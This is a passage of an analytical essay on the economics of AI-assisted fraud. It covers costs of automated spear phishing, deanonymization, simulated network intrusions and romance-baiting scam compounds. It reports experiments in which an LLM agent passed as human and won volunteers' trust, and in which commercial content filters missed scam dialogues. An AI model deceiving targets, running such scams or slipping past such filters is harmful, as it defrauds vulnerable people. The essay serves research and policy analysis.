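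The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. One reason is that models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as those that don't. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) likewise distinguishes the computing needed for new abilities from the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which falls fast. Attackers benefit from falling prices only if last year's level of ability is enough for them. Goregaokar thinks it is, because deceiving people does not require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics.

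How often the search finds something useful matters even more than the price of reading. In the Enron test, the search found one affair in 150 mailboxes, so each secret took about $3,000 of reading at the original price. If, say, one person in ten would pay to keep such a secret, the attacker would spend $30,000 on reading for each payment. That cost falls to about $5,250 at $3.50 per mailbox and to $900 at 60 cents.

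Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, makes an assumption much more favorable to the attacker. He thinks it very likely that everyone has something they could be blackmailed over, such as an affair, a lie on a résumé or cheating in an exam. If every mailbox contained a usable secret, the attacker would spend only $200 on reading for each payment received, even at the original price.

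The Enron test can't settle who is right. The emails are work correspondence from around 2001, and the model searched them only for relationships. They have also been public for over twenty years, so the model may have been trained on them. Nobody tried to collect money, so the test shows that a model can find leverage but not how much money an attacker could get with it.

Two other experiments in the paper show that cheap automated searches work well on the private files of somebody who probably has something to hide, but can still waste money on random material. For at most $15, a model processed 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, and identified three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. Another model searched a million random images from the web for sensitive material. At about a cent per image, that search costs $10,000, and it found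 12 images with real financial information, or more than $800 for each.

### When an error costs more than one victim

For many businesses, the main reason not to rely on LLMs is that the models make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues argue that these mistakes hardly matter to an attacker. If 10% of attacks fail because the model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the yield.

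The software developer Glyph (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Communication*, though he has a much lower opinion of AI. He thinks that checking an AI's output often takes as much effort as doing the work, so the technology is worthwhile only for people who can make someone else do the checking. Fraudsters can do this because the recipient of a fraudulent message has to work out whether it is true, and the sender loses almost nothing if the recipient sees through it.

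Schneier and Raghavan argue that the models' tendency to make things up helps scammers, because a con artist has to improvise. This holds for a scammer posing as a stranger looking for romance, who can invent a childhood and a job as the conversation goes along, but less so for one posing as the victim's boss, who must not get a colleague's name wrong. The more an attack relies on facts about the target, the more chances it has to get one wrong, so errors should hurt individualized attacks more than generic ones.

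A mistake can also lose the attacker more than one victim. The 10% rule applies only if a failed attempt doesn't affect the others. Suppose an attacker plans 10,000 attempts, the model makes a mistake in 10% of them, and one mistake in 100 leads to a report that shuts down the whole campaign. On average, the campaign would end after about 1,000 attempts, a tenth of the planned total, so a 10% error rate would reduce the yield by about 90%.

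The attacker can start again, of course. If q is the chance that a blunder is fatal, r is the error rate and R is the cost of starting over, errors add about

r × q × R

to the cost of each attempt. With r at 10%, q at 1% and R at $2,000, this comes to $2. That is trivial beside $180 of labor, but it is more than the model's work costs if reading a mailbox takes 60 cents. If starting over also means losing a long-prepared identity or risking arrest, R is much larger.

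One example in the paper by Carlini and colleagues works against the paper's own rule. Some malicious programs spread by sending messages from an infected computer to the owner's contacts. Any contact who isn't fooled may warn the owner, and the attacker can then lose the computer as well as the contact. Carlini and colleagues expect LLMs to reduce this risk by choosing more susceptible contacts and imitating the owner's style. That may well work, but then the quality of the messages matters a great deal.

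Programmers who use the language Rust were targeted in a similar way. Goregaokar, who is on the Rust project's security response team, says on Complex Systems that a programmer was asked to download some code for a job interview and had Claude check it first. Claude identified it as malware and the programmer reported it, so one careful target was enough to alert the team whose job is to warn everyone else. There were at least five reports of similar approaches to well-known members of the community. Goregaokar doesn't know whether anyone fell for it.

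Human fraudsters make mistakes too, so the relevant comparison is how many more an AI makes. An AI may also repeat the same mistake with thousands of people, which gives defenders a pattern to look for. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* anticipated this and suggested that attackers could compensate by varying the details for each target and learning from the many results.

Checking the AI's work before acting on it avoids many mistakes, but it can bring back the labor that the AI saved. When Carlini and colleagues had a model look for security flaws in 200 little-used browser extensions, it reported 54 flaws, which the researchers had to check by hand. Only 19 were real, and three of those were serious. The model cost $270. If a specialist earning $50 an hour spent half an hour on each report, the checking would cost $1,350, five times as much as the model.

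They expected later models to do the checking themselves, which is reasonable for software because an attempted break-in either works or it doesn't. Carlini notes that an attacker can therefore keep trying until something succeeds. On a benchmark of about 1,000 programs with known flaws, the best model at first found about 13% of the flaws, and a newer model with 30 tries at each reached 66%. An attacker can't retry a conversation in the same way, because a person who has caught a caller in a lie will remember it.

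### What remains to be paid, and whether attackers are adopting AI

The fourth premise gets the least attention from people who make the argument. The toy model of Carlini and colleagues includes the cost of turning an attack into money in "profit per exploit", along with everything else the attacker spends on a victim. Their experiments don't measure that cost. They also assume that attackers can exchange time and money freely, an assumption they call simplistic. It rules out shortages that money can't fix at the usual price, such as a lack of people willing to receive stolen funds.

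*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* lists payment processing among the tasks criminals might automate, but does not explain how. McKenzie expects a "tidal wave" of AI-assisted fraud, but spends a good part of the episode on how hard it is to move stolen money.

There is better evidence that criminals have adopted AI. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI shut down a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for several kinds of fraud at once. Its members held long romantic conversations under false names, posed as investment experts and police, and generated pictures of forged passports and legal notices. The security researcher Yisroel Mirsky and his colleagues drew on 145 interviews with insiders at crime syndicates in Southeast Asia and found that the syndicates routinely used LLMs.

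Criminals also use AI to do work they lack the skills for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes malware developers who could not have written or repaired the core parts of their programs without Claude. Anthropic banned their account, but a company can enforce a ban only on models it hosts. McKenzie estimates that freely downloadable models are three to six months behind the best ones, and users can remove the safety training from these models.

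Cheap human labor could slow criminals' adoption of AI, since a syndicate that pays its workers very little, or holds them captive, saves less by replacing them. The phishing researcher Fred Heiding says AI models are more cost-efficient than scammers even in lower-income countries. McKenzie thinks criminals have so far underinvested in LLMs, much as ordinary companies have, and will catch up once their first experiments succeed.

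The Cambodian group, however, still relied on people, who used a chatbot to help them. If such help lets one person handle twice as many targets, labor costs fall from $180 to $90 per target. With $20 of other costs, the threshold in the earlier example falls from $40,000 to $22,000. If one person can handle ten times as many, it falls to $7,600. It gets close to $4,000 only if software runs the conversation with almost no human help.

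## What AI-run research, messages and intrusions cost per target

Researchers have tested AI at finding out about a person, writing to them, and breaking into a network, and it usually cost far less than the people it would replace. But most of the published prices cover little more than computing, and attackers have other expenses.

### Researching a person

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested a tool that looks people up online and emails them. They recruited 101 people around universities, offering a $5 gift card for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails, and participants gave their affiliation and field of work. For about half of them, a GPT-4o agent searched the web, usually read two to five pages, and wrote a profile of the person's interests, projects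 and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8% the agent found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described someone else.

The research and email together cost about four cents in computing per person. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person, most of it spent on research. That time costs about $3 at $5.47 an hour, the researchers' figure for wages in Russia, and about $19 at the average US wage of $34.55. The tool was therefore at least 75 times cheaper than even low-paid labor.

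The 88% probably overstates the tool's performance, because the participants had supplied the details that distinguish two people with the same name. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) studied the 7,741 employees of a German university with software that had only each person's email address to search for. The software found public information attached to the addresses of 4,010 employees, or 52%. Low-cost research was no help with the other 48%, because there was no public information to read.

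Identifying someone who writes under a pseudonym costs more. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then had an LLM agent try to identify the users. The agent named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. Lermen and colleagues think the same job could take a human investigator hours. Even two hours would cost $11 at the Russian wage and $69 at the American one.

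People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. They also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, and it refused or gave no answer for the other 22. If these attempts also cost $1 to $4 each, each correct answer cost about $4 to $15. That is a small sum for an attacker who badly wants one name, but trying to identify a million people at the same rate would cost $1 million to $4 million.

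### Writing the message

Personalized emails were already cheap in 2023. That year Hazell used Wikipedia to generate emails to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, but didn't send them. Czybik and colleagues put the cost at a few cents per email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an attacker with an LLM would pay 25 cents for an ordinary phishing attack and 34 cents for a fully automated personalized one. But in tests on 112 people, up to 44% clicked on a link in GPT-4's emails, compared with up to 79% for emails in which skilled people had applied psychological techniques.

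Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, put the price of an email much lower, at $0.002 to $0.004. That is still too expensive for the cheapest spam. The campaign in Herley's example could have afforded only two or three thousandths of a cent per message for personal detail, roughly a hundredth of that price. For more lucrative attacks, whether a personal email is worth the price depends on how many more people it fools.

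In the 2024 experiment, AI seemed to have caught up with human writers. Heiding and colleagues counted how many participants in each of four groups clicked a link. In the control group, 12% clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email. The rate was 54% for emails that the AI wrote from its profiles, 54% for an email by human experts, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and could correct. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same rates.

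These percentages correspond to three clicks in the control group and 13 or 14 in each of the others. In a group of about 26 people, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 71%. The experts had written a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join an interdisciplinary research project. The AI's personal emails therefore did about as well as one good email aimed at students in general. The experiment didn't compare them with emails that an expert wrote to each person separately. The human checks took 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email and brought no measurable gain, though at the Russian wage they cost 24 cents, six times as much as the AI.

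Czybik and colleagues had an expert, a senior researcher, write individually to 100 employees, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing to them. For 3,310 others, a chain of freely downloadable models did the reading and writing on a single graphics card. The remaining employees received one of two generic emails.

| Email | Sent | Clicked | Time per email | Cost per email |
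|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4,331 | 3.9% | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% | 45 seconds | 3 cents |
| Personalized by a person | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes | 64 cents at $5.47 an hour, $4.03 at $34.55 |

In the study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalization raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7 among people with public information online. The researchers conclude that it almost triples the rate, which overstates the effect because they compare personal emails sent only to such people with generic emails sent mostly to people without public information. They also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information, and about 6% of them clicked. The factor of 1.7 uses that rate as the baseline.

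Personalization raised click rates least among the people with the most public information. Of these people, 6.3% clicked on the AI's personalized emails, barely more than the 5% to 6% who clicked on generic ones. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so their emails contained fewer concrete details. This limits the benefit to attackers, because people with a large public profile are often the most valuable targets.

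In other respects the test probably underestimates what AI can do. The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a brief trial. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. But its spam filter let the messages through by arrangement, which attackers can't count on.

An attacker's best method depends on how much a click is worth. Using AI costs 3 cents more per email than sending generic email and gets about four more clicks per hundred emails, or 75 cents for each extra click. A person paid $5.47 an hour costs another 61 cents per email and gets 14 more clicks per hundred than the AI, or about $4.30 for each extra click. An attacker who expects 50 cents from a click would therefore profit most from generic email, one who expects $2 from AI, and one who expects $100 from paying a person. On these figures, AI is the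 best choice when a click is worth between about 75 cents and $4.30, so it makes a difference mainly for victims of middling value, who previously weren't worth a person's time.

Personal detail does not always help. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write over 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, and concluded that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. An email typically included only one or two true details about the person, and the models made up most of the other names and places. Human raters found the emails less suspicious than real phishing emails, but the researchers never sent them, so it is unknown how many people would have clicked.

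Such inventions can reveal that an email is fake. For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. When an email mentioned only their workplace, they said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. When the model was also given their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project, this rose to 43.0%. More than half of the increase came from the last step, which added the coworker and the project. Participants had supplied both details, which an outsider would often struggle to find. Wrong details made people suspicious, such as a request for lesson plans sent to someone who doesn't write any. Since everyone knew that the emails were simulated, the percentages are weak evidence of how people would treat real emails, but the comparison between them is still informative.

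### From an email to a delivered attack

Once the email is written, the attacker still needs an address to send it to, an account or domain to send it from, and a way to deal with the people who respond. Czybik and colleagues collected addresses from public staff directories and guessed others from common names. That works for a university, but most private individuals are not listed in a directory.

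Heiding and colleagues tried to price more of the attack. In a slightly simplified form, their expected profit per target is

p × q × m − w × t − C,

where p is the chance that the target clicks, q the chance that a click leads to a payment, m the size of the payment, w the hourly wage, t the hours of human work, and C the cost of computing and domains. They took m from an industry estimate of $136. They had no good data on q for criminals, so they borrowed it from legitimate online marketing, where the median is 2.35% and industries range from 0.6% to 7.9%.

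At the median, a target whom the AI emails is worth 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. The attacker's costs at Russian wages are:

| Item | Cost per target |
|---|---|
| Computing | 4 cents |
| Domains, at $1 for every 100 emails | 1 cent |
| One minute of human work | 9 cents |
| Building the tool, spread over 10,213 targets | $1.58 |

The researchers valued their 260 hours of work on the tool at $62 an hour, or $16,120 in total. At the median q, an attacker needs 10,213 targets to recover that cost, and at that scale the full cost is $1.72 per target, 43 times the computing cost. With a million targets, building the tool would add less than two cents per target. The tool would probably also cost less to build today, since an AI can write much of the code.

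The paper's best-known claim, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, depends on these inputs, and the click rate may be the least reliable of them. If 10% of targets click, as in the German experiment, and nothing else changes, the attacker needs about 90,000 targets to break even, which is too many to draw from one well-chosen community.

Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are therefore probably too high. After paying for computing, domains and the minute of work, but not for the tool, the attacker has about $2.93 left per click. At the Russian wage, this pays for 32 minutes of follow-up. If all the labor, including that minute, costs $34.55 an hour, the money left pays for three and a half minutes. The hijackers of Google accounts spent 15 to 20 minutes on each promising mailbox, so at American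 wages cheap emails would have been of little use to them unless the follow-up became cheap as well.

### Breaking into a network

Intrusions take much more computing than emails. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, this one had strong defenses and no deliberate weakness. The models started without login details and had to take control of the company's research systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, in 15.4 hours. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, cost $429 and took 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

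Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. For $168, an attacker could hire a specialist at $50 an hour for less than three and a half hours. Few people could devise new techniques, as the models did, and use them to take over the network in that time.

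The cost of a successful intrusion depends as much on the success rate as on the price of computing. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier test network with 32 steps, and that it did so in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would pay for more than three attempts per success, on average.

The $168 covers only the break-in, and the conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. The computers ran automated protection software, but no security team was there to respond. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into outer machines first. Unlike most real companies' networks, this one was small and had no employees or cloud services.

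A criminal would have to make up for lacking each of these advantages. They could avoid the safeguards by using a freely downloadable model. AISI found that such models were four to seven months behind the best ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. It warns that they may take longer to match the most recent jumps. If they catch up just as quickly, safeguards on the leading models delay criminals by less than a year.

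A security team would raise the cost of each successful break-in. If it removed nine in ten intruders, each success would cost $1,680 in computing, plus the cost of the servers and accounts the attacker lost. An attacker who starts outside the network must also pay to get in.

AI models still fail against some targets at any price tested so far. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has them attack real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "Elite" category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the three lower categories, so models are improving quickly.

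If a break-in costs $1,680 and one in ten leads to a payment, that payment has to exceed $16,800 for the attacker to profit, an amount many small companies could afford. Even $168 is a lot to spend on attacking an individual's savings. In the earlier example, the victim's savings had to be 200 times the cost of the attack, or $33,600 here. At late 2026 prices, long automated intrusions therefore threaten organizations much more than people of modest means, though the median cost fell by 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

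## Romance and investment fraud: where conversation is most of the work

A thief can get somebody's savings without breaking into anything, by persuading the owner to hand the money over. In romance-baiting, also known as pig butchering, a fraudster befriends a stranger online, keeps up the friendship or romance for weeks or months, and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If labor limits any individualized attack, it should limit this one, because almost all the work is writing messages to one person.

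Most scams are quick, with nearly two-thirds of victims paying within 24 hours of first contact, according to PYMNTS's *Scamming Becomes $422 Billion Business With AI Assistance* (2026). But slower scams can pay much better. *Scam centres* (2026), from the organized-crime research group GI-TOC, cites an estimate from Ukraine that scams built on personal manipulation were 14 times as lucrative as simple online scams in 2024.

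### How a compound divides the work

Much of this fraud comes from compounds in Southeast Asia, where crime syndicates house their workers next to the offices and hold many of them captive. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan, Mirsky and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, conducted there between 2022 and 2025, and with five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees partly through aid groups and survivor networks, so they probably heard more from captives than from people who do this work by choice.

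They divide the fraud into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook stage, workers contact many strangers with "wrong number" texts or through dating profiles. They use the first few conversations to learn a person's age, job, city, family situation, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. This reserves labor for the people most likely to pay, as the absurd opening of a Nigerian prince email does.

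In the Line stage, workers build trust through weeks or months of daily messages, following scripts and playing invented characters. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job the syndicate chose because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

Once the victim trusts the worker, the worker has to hand the conversation to senior staff for the Sinker stage. The senior staff bring the victim onto a fake investment platform that shows large gains and often pays out a small withdrawal. Then they press for larger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to take money out.

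In one scam division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff worked on the Hook and Line stages. The other 13% managed the operation, carried out the Sinker stage, laundered money and ran the technology. The 87% figure covers only this division, though the paper's abstract presents it as a share of scam labor in general.

The compounds also suggest what happens when labor becomes very cheap. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) reports that syndicates have trafficked more than 300,000 people from at least 75 countries into scam operations in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Gressel and colleagues say that workers manage dozens of conversations at once. If 100,000 people were working at any one time, with 30 conversations each, they would be talking to three million targets. This supports the view that labor costs matter, since individualized fraud reached an industrial scale without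 LLMs once syndicates had captive workers. But the same syndicates also had political protection and professional money launderers, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of labor costs.

### What the workers use AI for

From late 2024, the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers typically pasted in a victim's messages and copied out a translation, a more polished version of their own draft, or a suggested reply. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described experiments by syndicates in which one worker used an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported that an LLM ran the whole Line stage.

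OpenAI has seen a similar pattern. Jack Stubbs, its lead scams investigator, says in Fox News' *Scammers using AI meet their match as OpenAI, tech industry fight back* that scammers misuse the company's models mostly for basic translation, and he calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution".

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men with advertisements for a fake dating agency. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where victims received a mix of human and automated replies until a "mentor" took over and pressed them for a series of payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

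In one letter, the network demanded 20.5 million rupiah. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at recent exchange rates it is closer to $1,200. A fraud that automates part of the conversation and asks for about $1,200 is close to what proponents of the cheap-labor argument predict, though people still handled the payments.

INTERPOL (2026) goes further, claiming that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns and that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. Even if agents can do this, syndicates may not let them. The difference in profit may also have other causes, since the best-organized groups are probably among the first to adopt AI.

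### A week of conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an LLM could handle the Line stage alone. They had 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. They told the volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a person, and the other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries and other support. The agent waited before replying, split long messages into short ones, added typing errors and restarted the conversation after long silences. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the relationship platonic.

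On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The LLM succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%, or about ten people against four. Volunteers also trusted the LLM more, giving it an average score of 3.78 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.31 for the human partners (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*).

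The difference in trust is unlikely to be luck, since chance alone would produce one this large less than 1% of the time. The result for the apps is less certain, and its strength depends on how many volunteers agreed to both requests. Two equally persuasive partners would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four volunteers who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the LLM's, and 18% of the time if none of them did.

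The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the LLM recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have worked on and had started telling volunteers about two days earlier. People may well install a friend's project more readily than a game, whether the friend is a human or an LLM. The researchers chose different apps to avoid making volunteers suspicious, but this means the experiment can't separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the request.

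According to the paper, the human partners were people from the university with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs, although Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams. A worker with months of practice and a quota might do better. The volunteers had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment did not test whether strangers would answer the LLM at all. They were asked to install a free app, which is a much smaller step than sending $20,000.

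The experiment is better evidence that an LLM can pass as human for a week. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but volunteers accepted excuses such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today", so small mistakes matter little in friendly conversation. Only one volunteer concluded without help that a partner was an AI. But when the researchers told volunteers that one of their two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It also suggests that volunteers could have noticed the signs earlier if they had had reason to look, so a warning beforehand might have made the LLM much less effective.

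AI companies have trouble blocking such conversations because the messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long dialogues of the Hook and Line stages and ran them through three commercial content filters. The filters flagged some of the dialogues, but always over an innocent remark. By contrast, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which use threats. If a person takes over before anyone mentions money, the company that runs the model sees only a friendly chat.

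Anthropic told Greenberg that it has since added new systems for detecting fraud, and that its newer model Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that these simulations probably include the request for money.

### Captive workers against computing

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than an AI model. A rough estimate shows why this could have been true in early 2025 but may not be now.

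Suppose a conversation lasts two months, with 50 messages a day, half of them from the fraudster. That matches the busiest of the dialogues the researchers generated. AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of input. If the model has to reread 10,000 tokens of instructions, summaries and recent messages before each reply, that input costs 3 cents. Writing the reply adds almost nothing, because the agent's messages were only 10 to 30 words long. Doubling the cost to cover supporting tasks, such as deciding when to restart a conversation, gives 6 cents per reply, $1.50 per day and $90 for the two months.

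If prices fall by a factor of 3.2 a year, the slower of Epoch AI's trends, conversation of the same quality would cost about $12 by late 2026, about 21 months after the experiment. If they fall by a factor of ten a year, it would cost $1.60. Lower prices help scammers here because a model from early 2025 was already good enough to win people's trust for a week.

A person with 30 such conversations has to send 750 messages a day, or one every 77 seconds for 16 hours. That pace is extreme, but The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP* reports that workers in the compounds handle several phones at once from early morning until midnight. At this pace, one two-month conversation takes 32 hours of work. The table uses a rate of $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used for phishing. No comparable figure is available for a captive worker, so the table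 uses an assumed cost of $300 a month for food, housing, guards and recruitment.

| Who writes the messages | One two-month conversation | Thirty conversations for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Worker paid $5.47 an hour | $175 | $2,626 |
| LLM, early 2025 | $90 | $1,350 |
| Captive worker, at an assumed $300 a month | $20 | $300 |
| LLM, late 2026 | $1.60 to $12 | $24 to $176 |

On these figures, an LLM cost more than four times as much as a captive in early 2025, which agrees with what the insiders said. By late 2026 it costs less, unless a syndicate can hold a worker for under $24 to $176 a month. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A model that rereads less text costs less. Many conversations are also slower than 50 messages a day, which favors the LLM because a captive's upkeep doesn't fall when there are fewer messages.

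Mirsky told Greenberg that syndicates may not "feel forced to automate" because they get free labor from captives and also collect ransoms for them. According to The Next Web, a captive typically has to pay more than $50,000 to leave. If one captive in 20 paid $50,000, ransoms would average $2,500 per captive, enough to cover the assumed cost of holding one for eight months.

But large workforces need buildings, and the buildings need protection from the police. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite $10,000 to $15,000 a month for such protection in Ukraine. For a center with 100 workers, that is $100 to $150 per worker a month, which is within the range of what an LLM would cost to do the same writing.

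The table also suggests that AI makes the biggest difference to fraudsters who have no captives. Replacing a captive with AI cuts the cost of a conversation by a factor of 1.7 to 12, compared with 15 to 110 for replacing a worker paid the Russian wage. A person with a 2% chance of losing $2,000 is worth $40 to the fraudster on average. An operation that pays wages spends $175 per conversation, so it should drop this person, while one with captives or a cheap LLM can afford to continue.

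Many scam workers do earn money. Amerhauser and Goodwin found that coercion is far from universal, and that fraudsters in Nigeria may keep as much as 40% of what they take, though this share is unusually high. At that rate, a $2,000 theft costs the head of the network $800 in labor. Replacing the worker with an LLM would save the head of the network much more than it would save a compound's operator, but might also lose the skill that brought in the $2,000.

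### Who takes the money

The insiders consistently said that senior specialists handle the Sinker stage. It is short, and a mistake can waste the weeks already spent on a victim. The specialist has to coordinate the fake platform and the laundering, and improvise when the victim resists. Gressel and colleagues therefore expect people to keep doing this part even if LLMs take over everything before it.

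This limits how much a syndicate gains from automating the rest. In the Myanmar division, the 87% is about 261 people, which leaves 39 others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the 261 costs $300 a month and each of the 39 costs $3,000. The larger group would then account for only 40% of the labor bill, and replacing all 261 people with LLMs at late 2026 prices would cut the total by 17% to 37%.

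The number of victims might not rise much either. If the specialists are already busy, sending them twice as many trusting victims doesn't double the number they can handle. They would choose the richest and ignore the rest, so the syndicate would earn more per victim, but people of modest means would be no more exposed. To reach those people, the syndicate would have to train more specialists or let software take the money.

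Software can be worth using on small sums even if it succeeds less often than specialists. Suppose a specialist succeeds with 30% of victims and spends $100 worth of time on each, while an LLM succeeds with 10% at almost no cost. The specialist is worth the extra money only if the victim has more than $500 to lose. Scammers also have less reason to fear wasting the earlier work when it cost $12 instead of $175. Full automation would therefore probably start with small thefts, while people continued to handle the large ones.

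Amerhauser and Goodwin describe a possible future in which one "curator" supervises many AI agents and steps in only when a victim needs to see a human face. They say this would remove any physical limit on how many people a single scammer can target. That would be true of the conversations, but if every payment still needed the curator, the curator's working hours would limit the number of victims.

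Legitimate call centers are a useful comparison because they do similar work without captive workers. GI-TOC notes that AI is already transforming them, but sees signs that people still matter a lot.

### The compounds in 2026

If LLMs were replacing workers, syndicates would recruit fewer people while keeping as many conversations going. A smaller workforce alone would be weak evidence of this, because police raids also shrink the workforce. If the compounds only moved, that would suggest syndicates still need many people and somewhere to put them.

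So far there is more evidence that scam compounds are relocating than that AI is replacing their workers. Southeast Asia still had hundreds of compounds in July 2026, according to a UN assessment reported by Fortune (2026), and many were staffed by trafficked people (DVB, 2026). An earlier UN report found that nearly three-quarters of scam operations were in the Mekong region, but that they had spread to Pacific islands, South Asia, West Africa and the Americas (Arab News, *UN urges scam center clampdown amid ‘staggering’ abuses*, 2026).

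OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the Cambodian group that ran several kinds of fraud with ChatGPT also used it to make job advertisements for "chatters", offering flights, meals and accommodation. Its members kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts. So a syndicate with easy access to an LLM was still recruiting people to chat, and apparently holding some of them by force.

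Some operations are also getting smaller. Amerhauser and Goodwin see signs that scam centers are moving to less visible premises, letting staff work remotely, and splitting into small cells that share scripts and software. They attribute this mainly to the attention that large compounds attract. In April 2026, police raided nine fraud centers in the United Arab Emirates and arrested 276 people, The Next Web reports, or about 31 per center. Groups of that size would find LLMs useful, but small cells are not necessarily a sign of automation, since Nigerian networks in South Africa already work in cells of up to six people.

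Raids on scam compounds could speed up automation. Gressel and colleagues argue that coerced labor becomes less viable as governments close compounds, which would make LLMs attractive even if their price stopped falling. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organization, told Greenberg that investigators have learned about the industry mainly through the compounds, but that scammers using chatbots could run the same fraud from a two-bedroom apartment.

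## The argument that other costs per target still limit the number

Scammers who run chatbots from an apartment still need accounts to write from and somewhere for victims to send the money. Needs like these are the basis of the case against a large rise in individualized attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that substituting AI for human labor could "produce far more attacks". The opposing argument has three premises and a conclusion:

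1. Every completed attack needs things other than labor, such as accounts, a way to receive money, and banks, platforms or launderers to pass it through.
2. The attacker has to pay for these things again with each further target.
3. AI does not make them cheaper.
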